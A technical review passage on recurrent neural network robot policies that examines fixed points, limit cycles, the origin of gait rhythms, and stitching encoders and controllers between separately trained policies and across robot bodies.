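Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, describe a network trained to switch between four rhythms. One of its fixed points had a pair of complex eigenvalues with |μ| = 1.008 and a frequency of 27.7 hertz. The network updated 1,000 times a second, so a full rotation took about 36 steps, during which a deviation from the fixed point grew by a third. The growth eventually stops because the neurons' outputs have a maximum, and the state settles into a loop. Without input, the network oscillated at 26.6 hertz, close to the 27.7 hertz predicted from the eigenvalues.

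### Testing for a limit cycle

A loop in a plot of activations is not necessarily a limit cycle, because nearby states also have to return to it. One test is the finite-time Lyapunov indicator. The researcher runs the system twice, the second time with a tiny disturbance, and measures the gap δ between the two runs. Over K steps, the indicator is

λ = (1/K) ln(δ_K / δ₀)

If the gap shrinks tenfold in 100 steps, λ is ln(0.1)/100, or about −0.023 per step. A positive λ means the runs drift apart.

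A negative value is not enough to establish a limit cycle, because a system that settles at a fixed point also produces one. The researcher also has to check that the state keeps moving and returns to its starting point after each period.

When a network generates its own rhythm, a disturbance that pushes the state forward along the loop makes the rhythm run early, and usually nothing restores the original timing. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories then levels off instead of vanishing, and λ approaches zero as K grows. A clearly negative λ over many periods therefore suggests that something outside the network is setting the timing.

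### Shared and divergent solutions to simple tasks

The largest comparison of fixed points comes from outside robotics. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: remembering the latest pulse on each of three channels, producing a sine wave at a commanded frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They trained 2,880 networks for each task, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and weight penalty.

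The geometry of the activations varied systematically with architecture and activation function in all three tasks. On the adding task, some trained networks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function.

The arrangement of fixed points varied far less. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where the state went. The resulting graphs of routes between fixed points were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, each commanded frequency had one fixed point in the middle of its loop. This point had a slightly unstable pair of complex eigenvalues whose frequency roughly matched the command. The input was constant, so the networks must have generated the rhythm themselves.

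Agreement was weaker on the adding task. All the architectures stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, but their arrangement depended on the activation function. The simplest networks summed the signal along one direction, while networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, used several directions.

The method also guarantees some agreement, because it can only compare networks with the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the others, less than 10% of the networks.

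Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They first trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle passing near it, and others passed through the target once before their activity died away. All three kinds solved the task, and before training the networks differed only in their initial weights.

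Larger networks showed similar variety. In one task, a network received two pulses and had to produce a third after an equal interval. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on this task and reduced each one's dynamics to a small graph. Four types of graph accounted for 93% of the networks. Some networks went through the same sequence of states to time both intervals, while others used separate sequences. In another task, networks had to remember the size of a pulse. Some stored it as a nearly fixed state and others as an oscillation.

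Architecture made some solutions more likely than others. The most common type of solution among networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs) occurred in none of the 400 simpler networks, although other types appeared in every architecture.

These results are compatible with those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. When Turner and colleagues repeated the adding task, they too found only differences of degree between networks. They suggest that the earlier tasks allowed less variety because they required a meaningful output at every moment, rather than only at the end of each trial as in their own tasks. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) fits this explanation. Its networks solved a simple logic task in several ways, including fixed points and oscillations, but all of them learned a limit cycle when the task was to oscillate.

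Networks trained to produce the same rhythms can still differ internally. Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks from different seeds, rewarding them only for the frequency of their average output. In the typical network, stopping the fastest 10% of neurons from oscillating eliminated the two fastest rhythms. But how much those two rhythms used the same neurons varied widely between networks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.92. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) similarly found that trained networks differed in which recurrent connections they could lose without harm.

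Robot policies probably fall between these cases. Like the sine-wave networks, a policy has to produce an output at every step, but a reward for forward speed doesn't specify which joint commands to output. If Turner and colleagues are right, policies trained to imitate one reference motion should have more similar dynamics than policies free to choose a gait.

### Fixed points in two ANYmal policies

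Fixed-point analyses of robot policies are much rarer. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) compared two recurrent policies for the ANYmal quadruped. Both were LSTMs, which are gated networks with separate memory cells. They differed in truncation length, the number of time steps over which the training algorithm traces an error back through the network. A longer truncation length makes it easier to learn how earlier events should affect the present action.

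| | 16-step truncation | 4-step truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Total fixed points | 3 | 7 |
| Sideways pushes reliably survived, in body weights | up to 3 or 3.5 | up to 1.5 or 2.5 |

The limits on pushes depend on direction and apply to versions that also experienced pushes during training.

Both policies walked, so walking on this robot does not require a particular number of fixed points. Rush and colleagues associate the extra saddles with poorer balance, but they analysed only one network for each truncation length. A 16-step policy trained from a second seed might also have seven fixed points, or it might have three and balance poorly.

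The search also held the sensory input at zero, which never happens during walking. Fixed points move, merge and disappear as the input changes, so the two networks could look more or less alike under realistic input. Searching at the average input over a stride, separately for each speed, would be more informative. Dynamical similarity analysis could then compare the policies' dynamics even if their fixed points still differed in number.

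When the 16-step network started near a fixed point and received no input, its state spiralled into one of its attractors and did not sustain a stride-like rhythm. A search for fixed points could still miss a limit cycle elsewhere.

When Rush and colleagues set the sensory input to zero and commanded the robot to stand, it stepped in place under the 4-step policy but stood still under the 16-step policy. If the input stayed constant, the 4-step network must have generated the stepping rhythm itself. The network's earlier layers still passed a constant signal to the memory cells in this test, so the conditions differed slightly from those of the fixed-point search.

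Rush and colleagues also found that the less robust policies kept walking after their recurrent state was set to zero. They interpret this to mean that these policies rely more on their sensors. But a network with its own limit cycle could also recover from a single reset, so the result does not show where the rhythm comes from.

A third policy, which had no memory, also made ANYmal walk. When all three policies were trained without pushes, the memoryless one withstood pushes better than either recurrent policy. A memoryless network has no internal fixed points or cycles, so ANYmal can walk without them as long as its sensors provide joint positions and speeds.

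### Smooth trajectories and pushes

The earlier ANYmal study that found the speed axis also examined the shape of the activity. Rush and colleagues measured "tangling", which is high when two similar states x are about to change in very different ways:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

Here ẋ is the rate of change, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a network's present state largely determines its next one, nearby states should change in similar ways and tangling should be low. During forward walking, the memory cells traced smooth, nearly circular loops, while the joint torques traced a more tangled figure of eight. The memory cells were also less tangled when the researchers compared walking in opposite directions.

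Low tangling is only weak evidence that the network generates its rhythm, since memory cells that smooth out rhythmic sensor readings would probably trace simple loops too. In a more direct test, the researchers pushed the simulated robot. The network's internal state returned to its usual loop within one or two strides, which they took as confirmation of a stable limit cycle. But the robot's sensors were still working, so the network and body may generate the cycle together.

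In the later study, Rush and colleagues disturbed the network's state instead of the body. A disturbance along the state's direction of travel shifted the timing of the gait, while one at right angles to it had almost no effect. A rhythm without an external timekeeper should respond this way, and ANYmal's policy had no clock input, so we would expect this result whether the network or the legs set the pace.

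### Limit cycles in mazes and video games

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim that recurrent policies share a type of dynamics, in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained policies to navigate small grid mazes, where they could see only the nearest squares, and to play video games with varied levels. The policies used simple recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a more recent design for processing sequences. Some learned by reinforcement learning with PPO, and others by evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

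Each policy played the same maze or level repeatedly. The game reset to its starting position after each episode, but the policy kept its memory. After a few episodes, the policy's internal state settled into a closed loop in every combination that Li and colleagues show.

The Lyapunov indicator was calculated over 1,000 steps for a GRU trained by evolution on mazes, and for a GRU and a Mamba network trained with PPO on the game Jumper. Its values were concentrated below zero for trained networks and above zero for random ones. For simple recurrent networks, the only evidence is example plots. Disturbed networks took much longer to settle in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving opponents or prey.

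The repeated episodes could explain much of this agreement. Li and colleagues themselves prove that rhythmic input is enough to produce a cycle under certain conditions:

1. Suppose that, for any given input, one update shrinks the gap between two internal states to at most a fraction c of its size, with c below 1.
2. Suppose also that the inputs repeat every T steps. Over one full period, the gap then shrinks to at most cᵀ of its original size.
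3. By a standard theorem about maps that bring points closer together, exactly one state returns to itself after T steps. All other states in the region converge to the loop through it.

If c is 0.98 and an episode lasts 50 steps, for example, at most 36% of the gap remains after one episode and about 0.004% after ten, and the network does not need to oscillate on its own for this to happen.

The same proof shows that if the input stopped changing, the loop would shrink to a single fixed point, because a constant input repeats every step and so T is 1. Li and colleagues report that one GRU's dynamics were contracting at all 50 points they checked along its loop. If the dynamics are contracting throughout the surrounding region, the network would stop oscillating there without a changing input.

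Li and colleagues argue that the cycles are more than a by-product of resets. They recorded the observations from one successful episode, fed them repeatedly to a trained network starting from 100,000 random internal states, and found many stable loops. Most produced the wrong actions, so they could not have kept the real game on the same course. Only a few clusters produced the right actions, and random networks had none.

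This shows that training shaped how the policies respond to repeated observations. Every loop in the test had a rhythmic input, so the test does not show whether the policies would keep the rhythm without one.

The loops also contained information that the policies used. Similar paths through the maze or game had loops that were close together in activation space, and distances between paths correlated with distances between loops at 0.75 to 0.95 in three settings. In the maze, implanting a state from a successful loop cut the time needed to settle on a good route from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomising the dimensions most closely related to the route removed this advantage.

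The correlations compare each policy's activations with its own behaviour, not with another policy's activations. Li and colleagues show loops from different architectures on the same game level and describe their shapes as similar, but don't report a similarity score. Their evidence therefore supports a shared type of dynamics more strongly than shared features. They also note that continuous control, which includes most robot tasks, might produce fixed points or chaotic activity instead.

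### Where the rhythm comes from

Animals provide the standard example of a self-generated rhythm. A central pattern generator, as *Neural Networks and Continuous Time* (2016) defines it, is a neural network that produces rhythmic output without rhythmic input from the senses or elsewhere in the nervous system. To find out whether a policy contains one, researchers have to rule out the other possible sources:

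| Possible source | Test | Result if this source sets the rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Hold every input constant | The rhythm continues |
| The body | Replay recorded sensor readings faster or slower | The rhythm changes speed to match |
| A clock input | Slow or stop the clock | The rhythm slows or stops |
| Episode resets | Change the episode length or remove the resets | The period changes or the loop disappears |

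The constant input should be typical of walking, because a network may oscillate at one input and settle at another. If the policy receives its previous action as an input, that has to be held constant too, or the policy's own rhythmic output will feed back into it.

More than one source can contribute. Zhang and colleagues describe the possibilities with an oscillator whose phase φ advances at the rate

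dφ/dt = ω + f(φ, x)

If f is zero, the oscillator is a clock that runs at the constant rate ω. Otherwise, the other oscillators or the robot's state x can speed it up or slow it down. Some controllers receive a clock signal and are also rewarded for matching it, so a rhythm they share is weak evidence of what the networks learned independently.

The clearest claim of a learned pattern generator comes from *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026). The researchers trained an LSTM and a memoryless network for the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped whose motors respond about 76 milliseconds late. Neither the reward nor the network design included an oscillator. When the researchers delayed the joint readings by another 320 milliseconds, the LSTM kept producing a regular 5.3-hertz rhythm, while the memoryless network's movements became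 much smaller.

However, a delayed signal keeps its rhythm, so this test does not remove the body's influence. Weddington and colleagues also set all the joint readings to zero. The LSTM's gait then had a correlation of 0.83 with its normal gait, compared with 0.70 for the memoryless network. A memoryless network can't produce a rhythm from constant inputs, so its high correlation shows that the remaining inputs, which included the body's motion and the previous action, were still rhythmic. The LSTM may have depended on them too.

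On the real robot, the LSTM ran without joint readings. Instead, a second network predicted the joint positions from the policy's commands and fed them to the LSTM. The rhythm could therefore have come from the two networks together.

The frequencies suggest that the mechanics of the real legs did not determine the gait's rhythm. If they had, halving the policy's update rate should not have nearly halved the frequency. The policy updated 50 times a second in simulation and 25 times a second on the robot, where the gait slowed to 2.8 hertz, so one cycle took about nine updates in both cases. Holding all the LSTM's inputs constant, including the predicted joint positions and previous actions, would show whether it could oscillate without changing input.

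### Holding, reaching and walking

A policy that holds an object still should have different dynamics from one that walks. The arm has to stop at a particular position, so the arm and network together should settle at a stable fixed point. Reaching should resemble moving toward such a point, with a different point for each target. Stirring or repeatedly turning an object would require a cycle, as walking does.

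There seems to be no published study that directly compares oscillations and fixed points in recurrent manipulation and walking policies, or even a fixed-point analysis of a recurrent manipulation policy. An early experiment in *A Differentiable Physics Engine for Deep Learning in Robotics* (2016) shows one difficulty. A simulated arm learned to reach a point in space to within a centimetre, but the researchers had switched off the network's recurrent connections. Because the network had no internal state that could settle, any fixed point belonged to the combined system of arm and network.

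The nearest comparison is the 16-step ANYmal policy, which stood still on one command and walked on another, so the same network can take part in both kinds of behaviour. Researchers could compare robots by training the same recurrent design on an arm and a quadruped, with several seeds each, then searching for fixed points at inputs recorded during each task.

An attractor in the arm policies and a cycle in the walking policies would by themselves be weak evidence of universality, because the behaviour already requires the whole system to come to rest or repeat. Comparing policies with the same behaviour would be more informative. If separately trained walking policies had an unstable fixed point inside the cycle, with eigenvalues that matched the stride frequency, they would share a mechanism that the gait alone does not guarantee.

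## Joining parts of separately trained policies

Stitching joins the first part of policy A, its encoder φ, to the last part of policy B, its controller ψ. With a map τ between them, the combined policy is

action = ψ_B(τ(φ_A(observation)))

Stitching tests whether the information in A's encoder can control behaviour, which a probe or a similarity score does not. Small errors can also build up, because each action affects the next observation.

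Connecting the two parts without a map usually works badly, even if the policies differ only in seed, because each training run settles on its own arbitrary coordinates. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes two solutions: expressing both representations in common coordinates, or translating one directly into the other. Both rely on anchors, which are reference situations presented to both networks.

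### Describing a state by its similarity to anchors

A relative representation replaces a network's activations for a state with a list of similarities to the anchors. If e is the network's representation of the state, and a₁ to aₖ are its representations of k anchors, the list is

r = (cos(e, a₁), …, cos(e, aₖ))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If e is (3, 4) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second network might represent the same states with every vector rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so that e becomes (−8, 6) and the anchors become (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8, so a controller that reads them can work with either network.

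Other differences between networks do change the cosines. For example, doubling only the first coordinate in the original network changes them to 0.83 and 0.55. Shifting all the points by the same amount also changes them, so researchers often normalise the activations first. Cosines also discard length. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative representation, so if a policy used length to represent the distance to a target, the controller would lose that information.

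### Policies designed for stitching

In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this method to simulated robot arms. They split each policy into two modules. The task module receives an object's position, orientation, velocity and goal position, and outputs 128 numbers. The robot module receives those numbers and the arm's joint angles, and outputs the action. They trained the two modules jointly using SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm. To choose anchors, they ran two preliminary policies, grouped the recorded task states into 128 clusters and took the state nearest the centre of each.

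The researchers first trained policies without anchors, using four random seeds for the same arm and reaching task. In two-dimensional plots, the task modules' outputs looked like rotated or reflected copies of one another. The researchers call them almost isometric, meaning that distances between points were nearly preserved. However, the plots show only two of the 128 dimensions. All four modules also received the same physical variables, so untrained modules might have produced similar shapes.

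Jian and colleagues then joined task and robot modules from different policies and tested eight combinations without further training. They compared modules that used relative representations with modules that did not, and with ordinary networks cut in half. The success rates were as follows:

| Combination | Aligned modules | Unaligned modules | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
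| 2 | 24.4% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Alignment clearly helped in the first three combinations, which were closest to the robots and tasks the modules had trained on. The unaligned modules did slightly better in combinations 4 to 6.

In combinations 1, 3, 7 and 8, the ordinary networks never touched the object but still succeeded in 3.0% to 8.4% of trials, presumably because the object sometimes started close to its goal. The aligned policies' success rates in combinations 5 to 7 were therefore about what an arm would achieve without touching the object. Alignment raised the share of trials in which the arm touched the object from 13.1% to 41.8% in combination 7, but lowered it from 80.8% to 55.6% in combination 6.

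A test on a physical UR5 arm gave a clearer result. Jian and colleagues combined modules from two simulated policies, one for the intact arm and one for the same arm with a joint locked. The aligned policy pushed the object to its goal in 8 of 20 attempts, while the unaligned policy never did. The robots in the simulations also differed only in which joint, if any, was locked, so these results are evidence about small changes to one arm rather than different kinds of robot.

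### Changing the camera

In a follow-up study, *Perception Stitching* (2024), Jian, Lee and colleagues varied the policy's visual input rather than the robot. They trained robot arms to imitate demonstrations using images from two cameras, each with its own encoder. In the largest change they tested, the first policy used hand and front cameras, and the second used close-up and side cameras. They replaced the first policy's front-view encoder with the second policy's side-view encoder and tested the combined policy with the hand and side cameras.

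To pair the anchors, Jian and colleagues chose 256 images from one set of demonstrations, then replayed the same arm movements with the other cameras. They also added a training penalty on the covariance between different features in each encoder's output, to encourage each feature to represent something separate. In simulation, the success rates for changes of camera position were:

| Task | First policy, no replacement | Stitched, no alignment | Stitched with anchors | Stitched with anchors and penalty |
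|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 41.3% | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift a cube | 0% | 36.0% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Move a can | 0% | 1.3% | 44.7% | 78.7% |
| Stack two cubes | 0% | 14.0% | 26.0% | 80.0% |
| Open a door | 0% | 0% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

The stitched policy kept one of its original encoders, but that encoder was probably not enough to perform the task by itself. In the first column, the unmodified first policy failed completely on four of the five tasks when it received images from the side camera. The new encoder must have supplied useful information, or at least replaced an encoder that supplied misleading information.

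On a real arm, the stitched policies succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, 85% at pushing, 80% at lifting and 45% at stacking, with 20 attempts per task. Policies stitched without alignment never succeeded on any task.

These policies were less independent than two policies from separate laboratories, because the second set of demonstrations was a replay of the first. On the three hardest tasks, much of their compatibility came from the covariance penalty rather than from learning the task. The study shows that engineers can build interchangeable encoders for different camera positions, but ordinary policies might not develop them.

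### Shared coordinates in a driving game

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) used relative representations in reinforcement learning from images. Their main test was CarRacing, a game that shows a car and track from above. They trained separate policies for green, red and blue grass, and for a zoomed-out camera. Other policies had a different task, such as driving slowly or using a reordered list of actions.

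The encoder is the network's image-processing layers, and the controller is everything after them. In R3L, the controller learns from the start of training to act on the cosine similarities between the encoder's output and the anchors' representations. Those representations change as the encoder learns, so R3L averages them over time to keep the controller's reference points steady.

R3L removes differences in rotation between separately trained encoders, but it does not directly train the encoders to match. For one policy's controller to work with another policy's encoder, the two encoders must still learn similar angles between their representations of situations. Success is therefore some evidence of shared geometry. But these controllers were trained to use only this geometry, and ordinary controllers may depend on aspects of the representation that differ between networks.

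Ricciardi and colleagues also compared two ordinary policies, trained without anchors and with different seeds and grass colours, on about 800 matching frames from the same drive. The policies' activations had little similarity when compared directly, even for matching frames. After conversion to relative representations, the activations for matching frames were very similar, as were those for some frames from different but similar-looking parts of the track. So the two encoders' representations of the drive had partly the same structure.

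### Translating between finished policies

Stitching ordinary, finished policies is a more direct test of universality. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, introduced a method for this called SAPS. It fits an affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift:

τ(x) = Rx + b

The method fits R and b to map the first encoder's representation of each anchor close to the second encoder's representation of the matching anchor. Matching anchors are frames made by either recolouring an image or replaying the same actions in two versions of the game with the same random seed. The fit uses no rewards or actions and leaves both networks unchanged.

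These are the average CarRacing scores for some of the combinations:

| Encoder trained on | Controller trained on | No alignment | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Green grass | 175 | 781 | 822 |
| Red grass | Green grass | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Zoomed-out camera | Green grass | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Green grass | Green grass, reordered actions | 106 | 781 | 846 |
| Green grass | Green grass, slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 |

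The first row gives the clearest evidence about seeds, because the encoder and controller came from training runs that differed only in seed. Policies that Ricciardi and colleagues trained and tested without stitching scored an average of 829 on green grass, so stitching with SAPS preserved almost all of their performance. In this game, an affine map was therefore enough to translate between encoders from different seeds.

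The camera result extends this to a change in observations, although the score of 714 was lower than the 872 of an ordinary policy trained with the zoomed-out camera. Changing the grass colour is a much milder test because the position and shape of the road in the image stay the same.

Even before stitching, R3L policies scored lower than ordinary policies in slow driving (624 compared with 996), so SAPS's large advantage in this task doesn't necessarily mean that it aligned the encoders better.

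### Why the same method failed at landing

SAPS worked much less well on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently on a platform. The experiments varied the background colour and gravity. With gravity at −10, unstitched policies averaged 221 points on a white background and 192 on a red one. Stitched policies averaged 8 to 52 points. The score was 19 when both parts came from policies trained with the same background and gravity but different seeds, so a different seed alone was enough to cause most of the loss.

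Joining these encoders to controllers trained with gravity at −3 gave scores of −242 and −204. SAPS still did better than stitching without alignment, which scored between −444 and −271 across all combinations.

Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that landing is especially sensitive to small mismatches between representations. A slight error can push the spacecraft off course and make it crash, which carries a large penalty. They add that a few very poor combinations lowered the average.

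Their similarity measurements fit this explanation. In both games, matching frames had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.99 after alignment. But a cosine of 0.95 means an angle of 18 degrees between two representations, and the average does not show whether the remaining error affects something the controller depends on, such as vertical speed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But even small errors on individual frames can lead to a crash if each one changes what the policy observes next.

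The fitting method may also be partly responsible. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching activations directly can be too strict, because it ignores which directions the later layers use. The map might reproduce the background accurately but blur the small differences that matter for landing. The paper proposes fitting the map so that the later layers' activations also match those in the intact network. Trying this on LunarLander would help show whether the encoders lack a common representation or SAPS failed to find the right map between them.

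Walking robots are probably more like LunarLander than CarRacing in this respect, because a small error in estimating body tilt can cause a fall. So if a stitched walking policy fell, that would be weak evidence against shared features, unless the researchers also measured its errors before the fall.

### When a working combination is misleading

A stitched policy can succeed even if its parts represent very different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image network to classify patches of plain colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then froze both networks and trained a small layer between them to classify the colours using the second half of the digit network. The combined network reached 100% accuracy on the colours, compared with 99.0% for the intact digit network on digits.

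The middle layer had learned to turn each colour into activations that the digit network would classify as a particular digit. When Smith and colleagues replaced the first network with ten clusters of random noise, one for each digit, the combination still matched the intact network's accuracy. Earlier work also gave reason for caution. According to Smith and colleagues, *Model Stitching* found that late layers of one network could often feed much earlier layers of another with little loss of accuracy.

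This criticism also applies to SAPS, though less strongly, because its map is trained to match activations rather than to perform the task. If a researcher paired each noise cluster with images of one digit, an affine map could send the centre of each cluster to the average activations for that digit. The digit network would probably classify the result correctly, but the pairing would have supplied the information linking each cluster to a digit.

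Pairing anchors in control policies likewise assumes that the researcher already knows which situations correspond. This is easy when two images show the same stretch of road in different colours, but much harder for a humanoid and a quadruped, whose strides have no obvious one-to-one correspondence. Maiorca (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that correspondence reveals a geometry the networks already share. This is plausible if the map also works in situations outside the anchors. A good fit on the anchors alone would be weak evidence, because with few anchors the map could match any pairing.

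The CarRacing results pass this test at least in part. The stitched policies controlled the car themselves on ten tracks, so they must have encountered many frames outside the anchor set, and matching ten clusters alone would not have kept the car on the road.

Stitching can also miss differences between encoders when the controller needs only a few variables. Suppose one encoder represents the position of the road, the car's speed and the texture of the grass, while another represents the road position, the speed and the time since the start. If the three variables in each encoder are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA between the encoders is 0.67. A linear map could translate the road position and speed perfectly, and a controller that used only those two would drive as well as before. This would show that the encoders share what this controller needs, but not that they share all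 their features.

Researchers could estimate how much the encoders share by restricting the map to its most important directions and adding them back one at a time. If the car drove normally with three directions out of hundreds, the result would support a much narrower claim about what the encoders share than if it needed fifty. Researchers could also stitch in an untrained encoder, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests as a way to measure how much the stitching itself has learned. Images already contain the road's position, so a fitted map might recover it even from random features. Ricciardi and colleagues did not report this comparison for SAPS, so it is unclear how much of its success depended on what the encoders had learned.

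None of these studies joined policies for very different bodies. Results from encoders trained to align images of different robots, or from policies trained jointly on several bodies, can't substitute for such a test, because that training encourages the agreement that stitching is meant to detect.

### Interchangeable world models

Sometimes separately trained networks can replace each other without any map. *ControlVAE* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated human character to imitate recorded movements. Its system includes a world model, which predicts how the character will move after a given action. The researchers trained two world models from different seeds, then used each to train a new policy to steer the character in a chosen direction. Both policies used the same previously trained network to turn movement skills into actions, and their results were very close.

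Yao and colleagues concluded that world models from different seeds can replace each other. This is weaker evidence of universality than it may seem, because the interface between the world model and the rest of the system was fixed before training. Both models received the position, orientation and velocity of each body part, along with the target joint rotations, and predicted changes in velocity. They could therefore be interchangeable simply because they made similar predictions, even if their internal features differed.

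The steering policies also learned after the swap, so each could adapt to its own world model. The comparison covered only one pair of seeds and one task. It shows that the two models behaved similarly enough for training, but they may have represented the character's motion differently.

A better test would join the first two layers of one of the same models to the last two of the other, using an affine map fitted on recorded movements. Each model has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. If the combined model predicted new movements accurately but a version with untrained first layers did not, the two models would share learned internal structure as well as inputs and outputs.

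## Features across different robot bodies

A feature can recur in policies for two different robots only if it tracks something that both robots have. A humanoid with 19 joints and a quadruped with 12 do not share the same set of joint angles. But each has a trunk that moves at some speed, feet that support its weight and a stride that repeats, and each may be partway through a task. Features that track these shared properties are the natural candidates for features that do not depend on the body.

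Researchers need a precise definition of each candidate before they can look for it. For trunk velocity, metres per second may be the wrong unit. Biologists often compare animals of different sizes by their Froude number, v²/gL, where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is leg length. At 1 metre per second, a robot with 0.25-metre legs has a Froude number of 0.41, and one with 0.9-metre legs has a Froude number of 0.11. The longer-legged robot would have to walk at 1.9 metres per second to match the other. If both policies represented speed relative to leg length, a probe fitted to one robot's speed in metres per second would misjudge the other's by a factor of almost two.

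The other candidates raise similar problems. Two feet on the ground is full support for a humanoid but half for a quadruped, so total force on the feet as a fraction of body weight is easier to compare than the number of feet in contact. Gait phase must be measured from a common starting point, but a humanoid's stride has two footfalls and a hexapod's has six. Task progress, such as which of four targets a robot arm should reach next, is the easiest to compare because its definition doesn't depend on the body.

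Engineers who deliberately build a shared representation must define which poses count as similar across bodies. Yan and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Unified Latent Space for Cross-Embodiment Robot Control*, trained encoders for humans and several humanoid robots. They counted two arm poses as similar if the limbs had similar rotations and the hands had similar positions relative to the shoulder, scaled by arm length. Training then pulled similar poses together in the latent space and pushed dissimilar ones apart. Because training imposed this agreement between bodies, it is not evidence that ordinary policies would develop it.

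### One network for many bodies

Most of the evidence about features across bodies comes from single networks trained on many robots. The largest example is *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), which used 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods. The robots differed in link size, number of knees per leg and joint limits. The researchers trained one expert policy per robot with reinforcement learning, then trained a single network to imitate the experts for 817 of the robots.

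The network handles different numbers of joints in four steps:

1. For each joint, one encoder reads a fixed description of the joint and its motor, and another reads the joint's current sensor values.
2. The network weights the encoded sensor values according to the description and adds them up over all joints. The sum has the same length however many joints there are.
3. A core network combines this sum with the observations that every robot has, and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers called the action latent.
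4. A decoder combines the action latent with each joint's description and encoded sensor values to produce a command for that joint.

The action latent has the same size for every robot, so it is a natural place to look for body-independent features. In a two-dimensional plot, however, the latents form separate clusters for humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods. Within each class, they mostly divide by the number of knees. The paper calls the patterns across classes "less clear".

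In *PolyMorph*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that the internal representations of a policy for robots with two, three and four legs clustered by number of legs and body structure. Representations of robots that the policy had never controlled appeared near those of similar, familiar robots. When the researchers removed a leg from a robot, the new version formed a distinct cluster close to the original. The researchers suggest that the policy encodes structural features and has not simply memorised each robot.

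The inputs could explain much of this grouping. PolyMorph receives the mass, inertia and centre of mass of every link, and it fills the slots for missing joints with zeros. Its inputs for a biped and a quadruped are therefore very different, so even an untrained network might produce similar clusters. Plotting the untrained network's activations, or the raw inputs, would show how much of the grouping came from training.

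Other training choices can produce the opposite pattern. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, trained a policy on five robot arms and ten tasks. Its representations of recent movements cluster mainly by task, not by robot. But the researchers had used task labels during training to make representations of the same task more similar. The policy also observes the positions of the gripper, object and goal, and outputs a displacement of the gripper, so it doesn't have to handle each robot's joints.

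The policy may not depend much on these task clusters. When it was trained without the objective that used task labels, its success rate fell only from 93.2% to 90.6% on familiar arms and from 93.2% to 91.4% on new ones. A plot of that version's representations would show whether they still clustered by task.

### What a cluster plot leaves out

Two robots can share features even when their states form separate clusters. Suppose v is a robot's speed relative to its average, and a network represents robot A's states as (v, 0) and robot B's as (v, 10). The states form two clusters, but speed increases in the same direction in both. If the network instead represents B's states as (−v, 10), the clusters look the same, but speed increases in opposite directions.

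Most of these plots use t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close together in two dimensions. It does not preserve directions, so both cases could look the same. A single mixed cloud is also ambiguous, because two robots' states could overlap completely while speed increases from left to right for one and from bottom to top for the other.

A more direct test is to fit a speed probe on robot A and apply it to robot B, adjusting only the constant. The probe would score an R² of 1 on robot B in the first example above and −3 in the reversed case. Fitting a new probe for each robot would give a perfect score in both cases, so it would show only that speed can be decoded from each.

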